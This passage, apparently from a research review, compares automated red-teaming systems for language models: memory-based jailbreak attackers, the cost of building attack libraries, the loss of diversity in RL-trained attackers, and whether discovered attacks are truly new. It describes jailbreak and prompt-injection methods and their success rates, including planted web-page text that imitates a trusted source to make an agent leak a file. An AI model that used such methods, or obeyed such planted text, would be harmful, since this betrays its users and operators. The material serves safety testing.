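A strategy that helps on one goal in five and saves ten attempts each time saves an average of two attempts per goal, before subtracting the effort of matching. One that helps on one goal in 200 and saves 60 attempts each time saves an average of only 0.3. If matching takes the equivalent of 0.5 attempts per goal, a rule that keeps only strategies with a net saving deletes the rarer one. That makes sense if the attacker could have achieved the rare goal anyway, but if nothing else works on that goal, the attacker misses a failure it could have found.

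Smyth and Keane tested this with a system for valuing houses. Its 50 initial cases were enough to solve all 160 test problems. The system could then add new cases up to a limit of 75, after which it had to delete one before adding another. Deleting the cases with the lowest utility reduced its competence to 80% of the original level, while random deletion reduced it to 86%. A rule that protected cases no other case could replace kept competence at 100%. MemoAttack retires strategies partly by how often they have worked, so it could also discard one that is needed only for a rare goal.

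### MemoAttack with and without its memory

Zhang and colleagues tested MemoAttack on goals from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They used 100 goals to build the memory and 150 others for the test, with at most 80 attempts per goal, including drafts that the system discarded before sending. MemoAttack succeeded on 95.33% of the test goals against Kimi K2.5, 96.67% against MiniMax M2.1 and 93.33% against Qwen3.5. The strongest competing method on each target, which also reused material from earlier attacks, succeeded on between 81.33% and 86.67%. TAP, which carries nothing from one goal to the next, succeeded on between 52.67% and 57.33%.

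On Qwen3.5, MemoAttack beat TAP by 41 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues ran MemoAttack without its memory on the same goals, it still beat TAP by 19 points, so the memory can account for about half of the lead.

They also disabled other parts of the system one at a time. In the results below, the average number of attempts per goal counts each failed goal as 80.

| Version of MemoAttack on Qwen3.5 | ASR | Attempts per success | Attempts per goal |
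|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.33% | 12.06 | 16.59 |
| Reuse only, with no mutation or invention | 86.00% | 19.50 | 27.97 |
| No retiring or rejecting of strategies | 82.00% | 21.22 | 31.80 |
| Random selection from memory | 78.67% | 25.97 | 37.49 |
| No memory | 72.00% | 25.44 | 40.72 |

The version that picked strategies at random needed as many attempts per success as the version with no memory. It achieved ten more goals, which would have raised its average if those goals were hard. But after 20 attempts it had achieved only 25% of the goals, compared with 21% for the version with no memory and 90% for the full system. A full store of strategies is evidently not much use to an attacker that can't tell which ones suit the goal. This fits Nebel and Koehler's warning that reuse depends on finding a good match.

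Reuse alone produced about two-thirds of the memory's total gain in ASR, and mutation and invention added the rest. The version that could add strategies but never retired or rejected any did slightly worse than the reuse-only version, whose store couldn't grow. The utility problem would lead us to expect this, but the difference is only six goals out of 150, so it could be chance.

A longer run with weeding switched on showed no sign of the utility problem. Over 400 goals on Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per goal fell from 19.74 in the first 50 goals to 10.92 in the last 50. No version without a memory was run on the same sequence, so easier goals towards the end could explain some of the decline. But the goals were in random order and the drop is large, so most of it is probably due to the memory.

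### RedCodeAgent and AutoRedTeamer

Guo and colleagues ran RedCodeAgent with and without its memory on 810 test cases, in the same shuffled order. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source code agent, the attack success rate was 70.25% with memory and 61.23% without it. Against a second code agent, it was 77.78% with memory and 68.02% without it. Gains of nine or ten points over this many cases are unlikely to be due to chance.

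The memory's contents seem to have mattered less. Retrieving five records instead of one raised the ASR only from 68.77% to 70.49% and shortened the average attack from 3.81 steps to 3.57. Loading 36 successful attacks into the memory before the start didn't help, as the ASR was 70.86%, compared with 72.47% when the memory started empty. Letting the attacker consult records from other risk scenarios had no consistent benefit either, with a slightly lower ASR against one target and a slightly higher one against the other. The useful lessons probably came mostly from cases in the same scenario.

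Guo and colleagues also pooled five simpler methods that had no memory, one of which was to send the test requests unmodified. At least one of the five succeeded on 68.64% of the cases. Running them in order and stopping at the first success would take an average of 150 seconds per case, compared with 121 seconds for RedCodeAgent. RedCodeAgent therefore took about a fifth less time, and its ASR of 72.47% was about four percentage points higher.

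RedCodeAgent succeeded on 82 cases where the simpler methods all failed, but the totals imply that the simpler methods succeeded on about 51 cases where RedCodeAgent failed. The 82 cases are therefore not strong evidence of greater reach, and they may be partly due to RedCodeAgent's tools as well as its memory.

AutoRedTeamer's memory made a larger difference. Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Dividing the average number of queries per case by the attack success rate (ASR) gives the average number of queries per successful attack.

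| Version of AutoRedTeamer | ASR | Queries per case | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 69% | 16 | 23 |
| Without memory | 43% | 24 | 56 |
| Attack methods chosen at random | 12% | 20 | 167 |

The version with a memory succeeded more often with fewer queries, so its lead didn't come from making more queries. Consulting the memory added about 10% to the tokens in each query, but the total per case still fell from 26,000 to 19,000.

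In AutoRedTeamer, random selection did much worse than having no memory, whereas in MemoAttack it did slightly better. The two tests aren't really comparable, because MemoAttack picked at random from strategies that had mostly worked before, and a model could still adapt them to the goal. In AutoRedTeamer, random selection replaced the model's own choice of a suitable attack method.

### The cost of building a memory

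All of these figures leave out the effort of filling the memory. Zhou and colleagues report that on Llama 3.1 70B, AutoDAN-Turbo used eight queries per case, plus 60,000 for preparation. PAIR used 26 queries per case and needed no preparation.

Without the parentheses, AutoDAN-Turbo looks three times cheaper than PAIR. But the test had 240 cases, so the preparation adds 250 queries to each, and the real figure is 258, or about ten times PAIR's. AutoDAN-Turbo saves 18 queries on every case once its library is ready. At that rate it would catch up with PAIR after

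60,000 / 18 ≈ 3,300 cases

This leaves out AutoDAN-Turbo's somewhat higher attack success rate (67%, against 60% for PAIR). A researcher running one benchmark would not reach 3,300 cases, but a company that tests every new model on thousands of goals might do so fairly soon, provided the library still works on the new models.

In the table, AutoRedTeamer uses 14 queries per case after only 82 in preparation. But the 82 queries don't include the work of the people who invented its initial attack methods, including a prompt that a human expert wrote. Leaving this work out is reasonable if the reader is choosing a tool, because anyone can now use those methods, but it means the table doesn't include all the searching that the attacks took.

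For MemoAttack, the published figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. Building the memory took 1,145 attempts. The next 50 goals took an average of 19.74 attempts each, and the version without a memory averaged 40.72. The memory would therefore pay for itself after

1,145 / (40.72 − 19.74) ≈ 55 goals

This is only an illustration, because the two averages come from different runs.

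The answer also depends heavily on how many attempts a search takes without a memory. While building its memory, MemoAttack had only a few hints from earlier successes to draw on, yet it achieved 50 goals in those 1,145 attempts, or about 23 attempts per success. In the later comparison, the version without a memory used about 57 attempts per success, counting those spent on failed goals. The hints may explain part of the difference, or the earlier goals may have been easier. If searching without a memory takes only 23 attempts per goal, the break-even point moves to about 200 goals, even allowing for the memory's improvement over time.

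However, counting all 1,145 attempts overstates the effort needed to build the memory. A tester who wanted to try those goals anyway would have made most of the attempts without a memory, so building one would have added little work.

The claim that memory saves effort is well supported for MemoAttack, even when every attempt is counted. Over the 150 test goals on Qwen3.5, the full system achieved 140 goals in about 2,490 attempts, or 3,630 with the building phase. The version without a memory achieved 108 in about 6,110 attempts. Models also have to turn old attacks into strategies and read the strategies later, but that extra work would have to be very large to outweigh the reduction in attempts.

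### What a capped budget hides

It is much less clear that the memory let MemoAttack reach failures that search would have missed. On Qwen3.5, the full system achieved 34 goals that the version without a memory did not, while that version achieved only two that the full system did not. But the test shows only that the version without a memory failed on those 34 goals within 80 attempts, and it might have achieved some of them with more.

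Suppose that each attempt on any goal has a 5% chance of success with a memory and a 1% chance without one. After 80 attempts per goal, the ASRs are 98% and 55%. The attacker without a memory also reaches 98% after 400 attempts, so the memory only makes the attacker five times faster. Now suppose instead that, without a memory, 55% of the goals are easy and the rest are impossible. The ASR without a memory is again 55% after 80 attempts, but more attempts will never raise it. A test that stops at 80 attempts can't distinguish the two cases.

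The results at smaller budgets suggest that much of MemoAttack's advantage is speed. The full system reached its final ASR of 93.33% within 40 attempts. The version without a memory rose from 20.67% after 20 attempts to 72.00% after 80, achieving 77 of its 119 remaining goals in those 60 attempts. If it achieved the same share of the 42 goals still left in another 60 attempts, it would add about 27 and reach an ASR of 90%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the remaining goals are likely to be the hardest, but a larger budget could still close most of the 21-point gap.

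RedCodeAgent's results are also hard to interpret, because its memory might help by changing when the attacker gives up. The agent could take up to 35 steps per case, but many of its failed attacks ended after eight to ten. Extra tries did help four simpler methods that had no memory. When Guo and colleagues allowed them three rounds per case, their ASRs rose by four to 12 points, though all stayed well below RedCodeAgent's.

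A direct test for MemoAttack would be to run the version without a memory for several hundred more attempts on each of the 34 disputed goals. Its search tree has only five levels, so it would need deeper trees or several new ones. If it achieved nearly all of the 34, the memory had only saved effort. If it stopped making progress with many goals left, that would be good evidence that the memory reaches more failures, although no finite run can prove that a goal is impossible without it. The full system's runs should also be repeated, because some of its successes on the 34 may have been luck.

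Longer runs would also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success, then 400 failed attempts on each goal would produce at least one false success on 33% of the goals. An attacker without a memory could appear to catch up through these errors alone. Zhang and colleagues asked three outside experts to check 100 of their judge's scores, and the experts agreed closely with the judge. But the sample was spread evenly over scores from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success, so the experts checked just ten responses that the judge had counted as successes. In a longer run, people would need to read the late successes before counting them.

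## Which approach runs out of new failures?

An attacker is saturated when further effort turns up few or no new failure types. Attackers that search for new attacks can saturate, because a language model has habits that limit what it finds even when it starts every goal from nothing. People tend to expect saturation only from attackers with a store, since these keep returning to the same entries while a search might always find something else.

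Suppose the garden center's attacker is capable of 13 ideas. It picks each of three favorites 30% of the time and each of ten rarer ideas 1% of the time, whatever it tried before. The expected number of different ideas it has tried after n attempts is the sum, over all 13, of

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of picking that idea. This comes to 3.9 ideas after 10 attempts, 9.3 after 100 and 11.7 after 200, and it can never pass 13. New ideas arrive more and more slowly, although the attacker stores nothing. Now suppose that training makes it pick each favorite 33% of the time and each rarer idea 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts it has tried only four ideas on average. An attacker that reads the target's replies should do better than this, because a refusal can prompt an idea it would rarely have had otherwise. Still, an attacker can saturate without a store, and training can make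 it happen sooner.

### Early evidence from 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, compared several ways of using earlier successes. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the attacker was built on the same language model, and a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The simplest attacker wrote 500,000 questions without seeing any examples. A second attacker saw five of these questions each time it wrote a new one. The draw heavily favored successes, since each question had a weight of

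e^(score / 0.1)

where the score is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 150 times as likely to come up as one that scored 0.4.

Perez and colleagues also fine-tuned an attacker on the successful questions, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. To stop it from settling on a single question, they penalized it for drifting too far from its starting point, and tried three penalty strengths. In the results below, Self-BLEU measures how much wording the questions share, so a higher score means less variety.

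| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Shown earlier questions | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply. The attacker that was given earlier questions doubled its success rate, and its questions stayed almost as varied.

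The trained attackers also succeeded more often, so a fair comparison needs similar success rates. A smaller attacker, with seven billion parameters, allows a rough comparison. When the draw favored successes even more strongly, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, and its Self-BLEU rose by only 1.2 points. Reinforcement learning with the strong penalty raised the larger attacker's success rate by a similar amount, but raised its Self-BLEU by 9.5 points. On these figures, reuse narrowed the attacks less than training did.

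However, Self-BLEU misses some kinds of narrowing. The share of the smaller attacker's questions that were offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, so much of its improvement may have come from asking offensive questions more often. The attacker also drew on a large, fixed pool of examples. FLIRT instead feeds its successes back into its examples, and in some runs very few of its prompts were unique. The 2022 result supports drawing on a large, varied pool, which is safer than drawing on the most recent successes.

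### A library that stopped growing

AutoDAN-Turbo adds its own discoveries to its strategy library, which makes the library a better test of saturation. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies using Llama 2 7B as the attacker. They then ran this attacker and six others against seven targets, with the library free to grow. It stayed at 21 strategies for all seven targets with the original attacker, but grew every time with the others, to between 23 and 35.

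The size of the library depended more on the attacker than on the target, which suggests that the targets did not set the limit. Averaged over the seven targets, the library ranged from 25.1 strategies with Llama 2 13B as the attacker to 31.6 with Gemini Pro. Averaged over the six new attackers, it ranged only from 27.7 to 29.8 across targets, about a third of that spread.

The attack success rates (ASRs) are consistent with this. Letting the library grow changed the original attacker's ASR by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any target. For the other attackers, it raised the ASR in all 42 pairings, by between 0.8 and 4.9 points. So the new strategies were at least somewhat useful, and the original attacker had missed them.

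Liu and colleagues also let the system run until it had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy, then gave it seven strategies that people had published. The library ended up with 12 to 14 more strategies than it would have had without them. At most seven of these were the human strategies, so the system must have found at least five more after receiving them. Supplying the same seven at the start, when the library was empty, added only seven to nine. Liu and colleagues think the later injection worked better because the system could combine the human strategies with those it already had.

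The late injection also raised the ASR by four or five points in three of the four settings. The reported gain in the fourth is eight points, but it is doubtful because it starts from 73.8%, while the main results give 83.8% for what seems to be the same setup. The growth of the library is more informative, because it shows that the attacker had got stuck during the 3,000 fruitless iterations. Without the seven ideas from outside, a developer might have concluded that the target had no more weaknesses of this kind.

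### What a strategy count measures

All of these counts depend on how a language model classifies strategies as new or duplicate. AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizing model is supposed to avoid duplicates, but it might file "ask about a drink made from the plant" and "ask about a soap made from the plant" as two strategies, or treat both as "ask about a product". The library would grow in the first case and look saturated in the second, even though the attacks are the same.

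Combined strategies make the count even less reliable. One of the strategies Liu and colleagues list joins two kinds of persuasion under one name. A library of 21 strategies has 210 possible pairs, so a system that names each pair as a new strategy could add 210 entries without exposing another weakness.

In the main tests, the attacker model also wrote the summaries. If this was true of the transfer tests as well, each new attacker used its own standard for what counts as new, and some of the growth may reflect looser naming. The size of a library also does not reliably indicate how well its attacks work. Gemma 7B built a library of 73 strategies and Llama 3 70B built one of 56, but Llama's average ASR was slightly higher (57.7% against 56.4%).

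The gains in ASR partly answer these objections, since renaming old strategies shouldn't raise it, but they don't show how many of the new entries contributed. To find that out, people would have to sort the strategies without knowing which attacker produced each one. The models involved are also all from 2024 or earlier. The case that the attacker sets the limit is good, but the exact counts deserve little weight.

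### Copying the closest case

The way an agent uses what it retrieves from a store can also narrow its attacks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that did three ordinary jobs, which were querying medical records, driving, and classifying network attacks. When the current task was very similar to the retrieved one, the agent's new output was usually similar to the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following.

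The attacker's tendency to copy stored attacks grows as the store fills up, because a larger store is more likely to contain a close match. If the garden center's attacker has only one stored success, about hibiscus, and its new goal is to make the assistant quote a wrong price, it has no close match to copy and is freer to devise a new attack. Once it has 50 successes, several of them about prices, it can nearly always find one to copy.

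For the three agents, copying is helpful as long as the stored answer is right. Xiong and colleagues tested four rules for what to store:

| Rule | Accuracy on medical records | Driving success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a small fixed store of correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Store what matches the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

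Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that added nothing to their store, because they copied their earlier mistakes and then stored the copies. Storing only what a language model approved helped with medical records, but on driving it did worse than adding nothing. This matters for red-teaming agents because their judges are mostly language models.

A good filter doesn't solve saturation and could make it worse. Repeating a correct method is useful for an agent that answers questions about medical records, but it leads an attacker back to the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues measured only how well the agents did their jobs, so their results don't show how much copying reduced novelty. Some of the similarity is also expected, since similar tasks often have similar right answers whether or not the agent looks at its store. Some stored cases had little influence even when the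 tasks were close.

Red-teaming agents show signs of the same thing. MemoAttack attributed more than half of its strategy-based successes to one original strategy and its descendants. But that strategy may have been unusually good, and MemoAttack can create a new strategy instead of reusing one. Experience-following explains how a library could narrow the range of an attacker's attacks, though this may not happen with every library.

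### Measuring what a trained attacker keeps

A trained attacker doesn't draw on a library of stored attacks, but its attacks can also become less varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains attackers by reinforcement learning, either against a fixed target or alongside a defender. Its best attacker succeeded on about 90% of goals against GPT-4.1, but its attackers tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request.

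Later in 2026, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce this narrowing and measure it. The measure is attack diversity retention (ADR), which compares the spread of an attacker's attacks with their spread before training. For each goal b, take all the valid attacks that the attacker writes after u updates, and let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) over every pair of them. Then

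ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over the same goals. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone.

Suppose the garden center's attacker has two goals, to get the word "chamomile" and to get a wrong price. Before training, the average distance between its attacks is 0.30 for the first goal and 0.10 for the second. After training, both are 0.12. The ADR is

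(0.12 + 0.12) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.60

even though the attacks on the price have become slightly more varied. The sums give more weight to goals whose attacks were varied to begin with. ADR also compares attacks only within a goal, so it wouldn't fall if the attacker began to use one identical trick on every goal while varying it as much as before. And because each attacker's own starting point is the yardstick, a high ADR doesn't mean that the attacks are varied in absolute terms.

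Tava trained a Qwen2.5 14B attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small open model, in three runs. Each round updated the attacker twice and then the defender once, for 24 attacker updates in all. The attacker's reward depended only on whether its attacks succeeded. To measure progress, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals and tested them on the original, untrained defender.

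| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Goals achieved on the first attack, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals achieved on the first attack, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The attackers became far more successful but lost more than a third of their spread. By the last checkpoint, at least one of the eight attacks on each goal succeeded in all three runs. A tester who counted only the goals achieved would have seen a perfect score and missed the loss of spread.

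Diversity fell unevenly. In one run ADR rose to 1.66 after two updates before it declined, and in another it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 partway through. Tava ended training after checkpoints had shown values below the 0.75 threshold, partly for budget reasons, so the final figures may slightly overstate the decline. The agreement between the three runs is still impressive.

Length accounts for some of the fall. The attacks nearly doubled in length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the fall was smaller, at about 30%. Even at the end of the runs, only 13% to 21% of the pairs of attacks for a goal were near-duplicates.

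The attackers did not necessarily abandon whole families of attack, either. An automatic classifier sorted the successes into seven families. In the first run, one family accounted for 79% of successes by the last update, but in the third run four families each accounted for between 17% and 32%. Both runs ended with an ADR of 0.63. ADR detects that attacks have become more similar, which can happen when an attacker drops families or writes the attacks within each family more uniformly.

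### How success narrows the attacks

AdvGRPO and Tava's attackers learn by group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares attacks on the same goal with one another. Tava's attacker writes 16 attacks on a goal, and each earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then uses

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

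to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each attack. If four of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a single lucky attack gets a very strong push. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero. An attacker that writes the tea question 16 times and succeeds every time therefore has no reason to change anything.

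Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in this loop where narrowing begins. One possible cause was the defender, which might learn to refuse some kinds of attack and leave the attacker with fewer attacks that work. To test this, Tava ran the training once with regular defender updates, once with the defender frozen, and once with the attacker learning at half the usual rate.

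| Training | ADR after 12 iterations | ADR after 24 iterations | Attacks that succeeded after 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender updated | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Defender updated, attacker at half rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, so the defender's changes weren't necessary for narrowing and seem to have delayed it. At iteration 12, training the attacker and defender together appeared to preserve diversity, but by iteration 24 the first two attackers had lost about the same amount of spread. The attacker that learned at half the usual rate kept more of its spread, but it was also the least successful, so at least part of its advantage came from having learned less.

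The successful attacks provide the stronger clue. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, successful attacks on a goal were closer together than the full set of attacks on it. An attacker that imitates its successes therefore imitates a narrower set from the start. New attacks also did better when they resembled old successes. Tava matched each attack to its nearest neighbor among the previous iteration's attacks on the same goal. If that neighbor had succeeded, the new attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often. This difference was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed.

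Late in training, between 80% and 92% of the attacks on the frozen defender began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 47% for attacks with other openings. For the updated defender, the figures were 62% and 52%. The attackers had largely stopped using approaches that still worked about half the time because another worked slightly more often.

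This account is plausible but incomplete. Tava didn't measure its central step, which is whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. Each kind of training also had only one run, and chance differences between runs were large early on. The first two attackers had identical training until the defender's first update, after iteration 2, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The results also depend on one embedding model to measure spread, one classifier to judge success, and one small target model. The attacks shared no more three-word phrases at the end than at the beginning, so a measure based on wording would have shown almost no decline.

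The defender's updates were small too, with at most 96 training pairs each. Late in training, 57% to 65% of new attacks still got past the updated defender, so it never blocked the approach the attacker used most. Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, retrains the target and then resets the attacker to its starting weights, which Tava's setup didn't do. Tava's result is a warning about small updates to one defender, the situation in which GPT-Red's early versions also became narrow, but it doesn't show that stronger pressure from defenders would fail.

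### Rewording is not enough

One remedy is to make the attacker's choice of words less predictable by keeping its entropy up. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and it usually falls during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps, two with different methods of keeping entropy up and one with neither.

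The first remedy added a bonus for entropy in the opening tokens of each attack. Self-BLEU fell from 0.42 to 0.30, so the wording became more varied, but the average embedding distance rose only from 0.30 to 0.34 and the ASR fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A somewhat larger bonus made the attacker write nonsense. The second remedy rebalanced the training updates to keep entropy steady, but the ASR and the embedding distance did not change.

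Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the bonus had mostly changed the wording. In the garden center example, the attacker might ask which herbal tea helps people sleep, what to drink before bed, or what a grandmother would brew for a restless child. All three questions use the tea idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favors whatever reliably works and does not encourage trying a different strategy.

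In their experiment, the attacker's instructions described an attack strategy, and it received a second reward for following them. Some of the sameness may therefore have been by design, and they acknowledge that they didn't try training with several sets of instructions. The comparison also lacks an untrained attacker, so it can't show how much training reduced the variety of attacks. Tava's attackers are useful evidence because they received no strategy and were rewarded only for success, yet their attacks still became less varied.

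Narrow attacks can also leave the defender poorly prepared for other kinds of attack. Training the defender alongside a 14-billion-parameter AdvGRPO attacker cut the ASR from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of older jailbreaks written in a different style. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's limited range may explain the smaller drop.

Rewards for diversity can fail in a similar way to the entropy bonus. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that trained prompt-injection attackers can satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unseen attacks stops improving during training. To address this, it keeps a running dictionary of the strategies the attacker has already used and gives a higher reward for attacks the dictionary doesn't cover. *CoFiBreak* (2026) also rewards differences in strategy rather than distance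 between embeddings, which depends heavily on the attacks' subject matter. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many kinds of successful strategy as the strongest competing method and achieved 98.8% of AdvBench goals within ten attempts.

That is good evidence that a better reward can delay saturation without lowering the success rate. But *CoFiBreak* uses a list of strategies that stays fixed during training, so its attacker earns nothing extra for a strategy outside that list. Diversity rewards can also destabilize training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that such a reward helped overall, but adding it to the settings that had otherwise worked best cut the success rate to almost zero.

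### Past successes in the weights

A library and a trained attacker can both produce less varied attacks over time because both build on past successes. With a library, the model is shown an attack that worked and tends to write something similar. Training makes the model more likely to write something similar without being shown an example. In both cases, each new success makes similar attacks more likely.

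Perez and colleagues came close to comparing the two approaches directly, because they used the same pool of questions for both. With earlier questions in its context, the attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time, and its questions had a Self-BLEU of 44.3. After fine-tuning on the successes, it succeeded slightly more often, at 8.7%, but its questions were slightly less varied, with a Self-BLEU of 49.8. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two attackers didn't learn from exactly the same selection of questions and the models are very old.

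The two forms of storage differ more in how easily a developer can undo the narrowing. If the garden center's attacker keeps retrieving the tea strategy, the developer can delete it or hide the whole library, and the underlying model can still produce attacks as varied as before. The developer of a trained attacker has to go back to earlier weights or train it again with a different reward. However, a developer can see a library fill up with variations on the tea strategy, while narrowing in a trained attacker is hard to notice unless someone measures how varied its attacks are.

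Attack libraries can stop growing, but search can also narrow. AutoDAN-Turbo's library stopped growing with one attacker and grew again with others. Reinforcement learning, a form of search, narrowed attacks in every one of Tava's runs, and evolutionary search can lose variety too. Fresh search with fixed weights doesn't build on its own successes, but it is still limited by the kinds of attacks its model tends to produce. No experiment here compared all of these approaches on one target and counted failure types as the budget grew, so the order in which they would run out of new failures is unknown.

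When new failures stop appearing, a developer can't easily tell whether the attacker is saturated or the target has no weaknesses left. AutoDAN-Turbo's results suggest an easy check, which is to try a different attacker model or add a few outside strategies and see whether new failures appear. Any that do are weaknesses the first attacker couldn't find. If none appear, the target may be sound, or the second attacker may have the same limitations as the first.

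## Are the new failures really new?

A second attacker may get "chamomile" out of the garden center's assistant after the first has stopped making progress. The developer then has a success that wasn't on record, but it may not be a new kind of failure. An attack can be new in at least four ways:

| What is new | Example at the garden center |
|---|---|
| The wording | The tea question, phrased differently |
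| The combination | A quiz about things people make from plants, after the attacker has used quizzes and such questions separately |
| The mechanism | A delivery note containing the word, which the assistant reads back to the customer |
| The target or domain | The tea question, put to a pharmacy's assistant |

An attack's mechanism is whatever makes it work. The delivery note doesn't depend on the assistant's knowledge of plants, so a fix for the tea question probably wouldn't stop the delivery note.

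A developer learns different things from each kind. If new wording gets past a repaired assistant, the repair was too narrow. If an old attack works on the pharmacy's assistant, the pharmacy learns of a weakness it didn't know about, even though the attacker has learned nothing. When people say that an AI system discovered an attack, they usually mean that it found a new mechanism. This is the hardest kind to establish, because someone has to know why the earlier attacks worked.

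### Old parts in new attacks

Several projects suggest that most new attacks are new combinations of existing techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labeled attack conversations by technique, and most needed more than one label. Role play appeared 331 times in combinations, while the technique that most often appeared alone did so only 51 times.

*Claudini* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it traced where an AI system's improvements came from. Coding agents received 33 published attack algorithms and their results, then repeatedly wrote and tested their own algorithms. These algorithms need access to the target's internal calculations, whereas PAIR needs only the target's replies. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again.

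Recombination was still very productive. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best published algorithm succeeded on 48% of 40 test goals, while the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agents succeeded on 75% and 80%. One combined two published algorithms. The other combined a published algorithm with iterated local search, which *Claudini* counts among the new ideas. But iterated local search is a standard optimization technique, so only its use in these attacks was new.

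The agents also depended heavily on the library. With all 33 algorithms, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its error score to 0.12. When it started with only one, its best score was 2.12, and it reached that score partly by finding another published method online. The setup may have discouraged originality, though, because the agents had to test every idea with a full attack run. The researchers suspect this made it hard to explore half-formed ideas.

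Ma and colleagues looked for shared parts in the attack programs that RedDarwin produced. They took the idea from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an earlier paper that breaks attacks into reusable elements to characterize unseen ones. After removing duplicates, they split RedDarwin's 65 retained programs into 364 mechanisms. Many mechanisms recurred across programs, including those RedDarwin had invented without assigned parents. Several of the inventions looked different but followed the same broad pattern, so ten inventions may amount to far fewer than ten new mechanisms.

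However, these findings depend on how finely people divide attacks into parts. Ma and colleagues sort their 47 starting methods into ten categories, a much coarser division than 364 mechanisms. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by four ways of searching and five ways of packaging a request, which allows only 20 combinations. Almost any new attack will fit one of those 20 combinations but will seem to contain something original if it is broken down into hundreds of narrow mechanisms.

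In a fairer test, researchers would build the list of parts only from attacks published before a certain date, then check how much of each later attack it explains. The list would have to be short and specific enough that it could fail to explain some attacks, since a part called "misleads the target" would apply to all of them.

Shared code isn't good evidence of shared ideas either. Fang and colleagues built a system that turns research papers into working attacks, and on average 82.5% of the code for each attack was reused. But the reused code handles routine jobs such as formatting messages, calling models and keeping logs, so two attacks could share all of it and still exploit completely different weaknesses.

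### An attack class found twice

The best candidate for a new mechanism comes from GPT-Red, an attacker OpenAI trained through self-play. According to OpenAI's announcement, an early version found a new class of prompt injection, in which the planted text imitates a source the target trusts. These attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. They tended to appear late in training, after simpler attacks, as we would expect if stronger defenders were forcing the attacker to improve.

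Wallace and colleagues describe the class as independently novel when GPT-Red found it. Three researchers also found it at about the same time, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains why it works. Because it was found twice, it is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's setup. The second discovery also suggests that anyone who knew the existing attacks well could have found it. Similarly, two of *Claudini*'s agents, built on different models, arrived at the same algorithmic idea.

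Ye and colleagues hid instructions in a web page that an agent had to summarize, and tried to make the agent leak a file. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. The new kind succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. The attack was therefore new to these models in practice, since whatever they had learned about resisting older injections helped little against it.

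But Ye and colleagues trace both kinds to the same weakness. The text an agent processes carries labels showing whether each part came from the user, a tool or the model itself. The model is supposed to use these labels to decide how much authority each part has. Ye and colleagues argue that it relies heavily on how the text sounds, a mistake they call role confusion.

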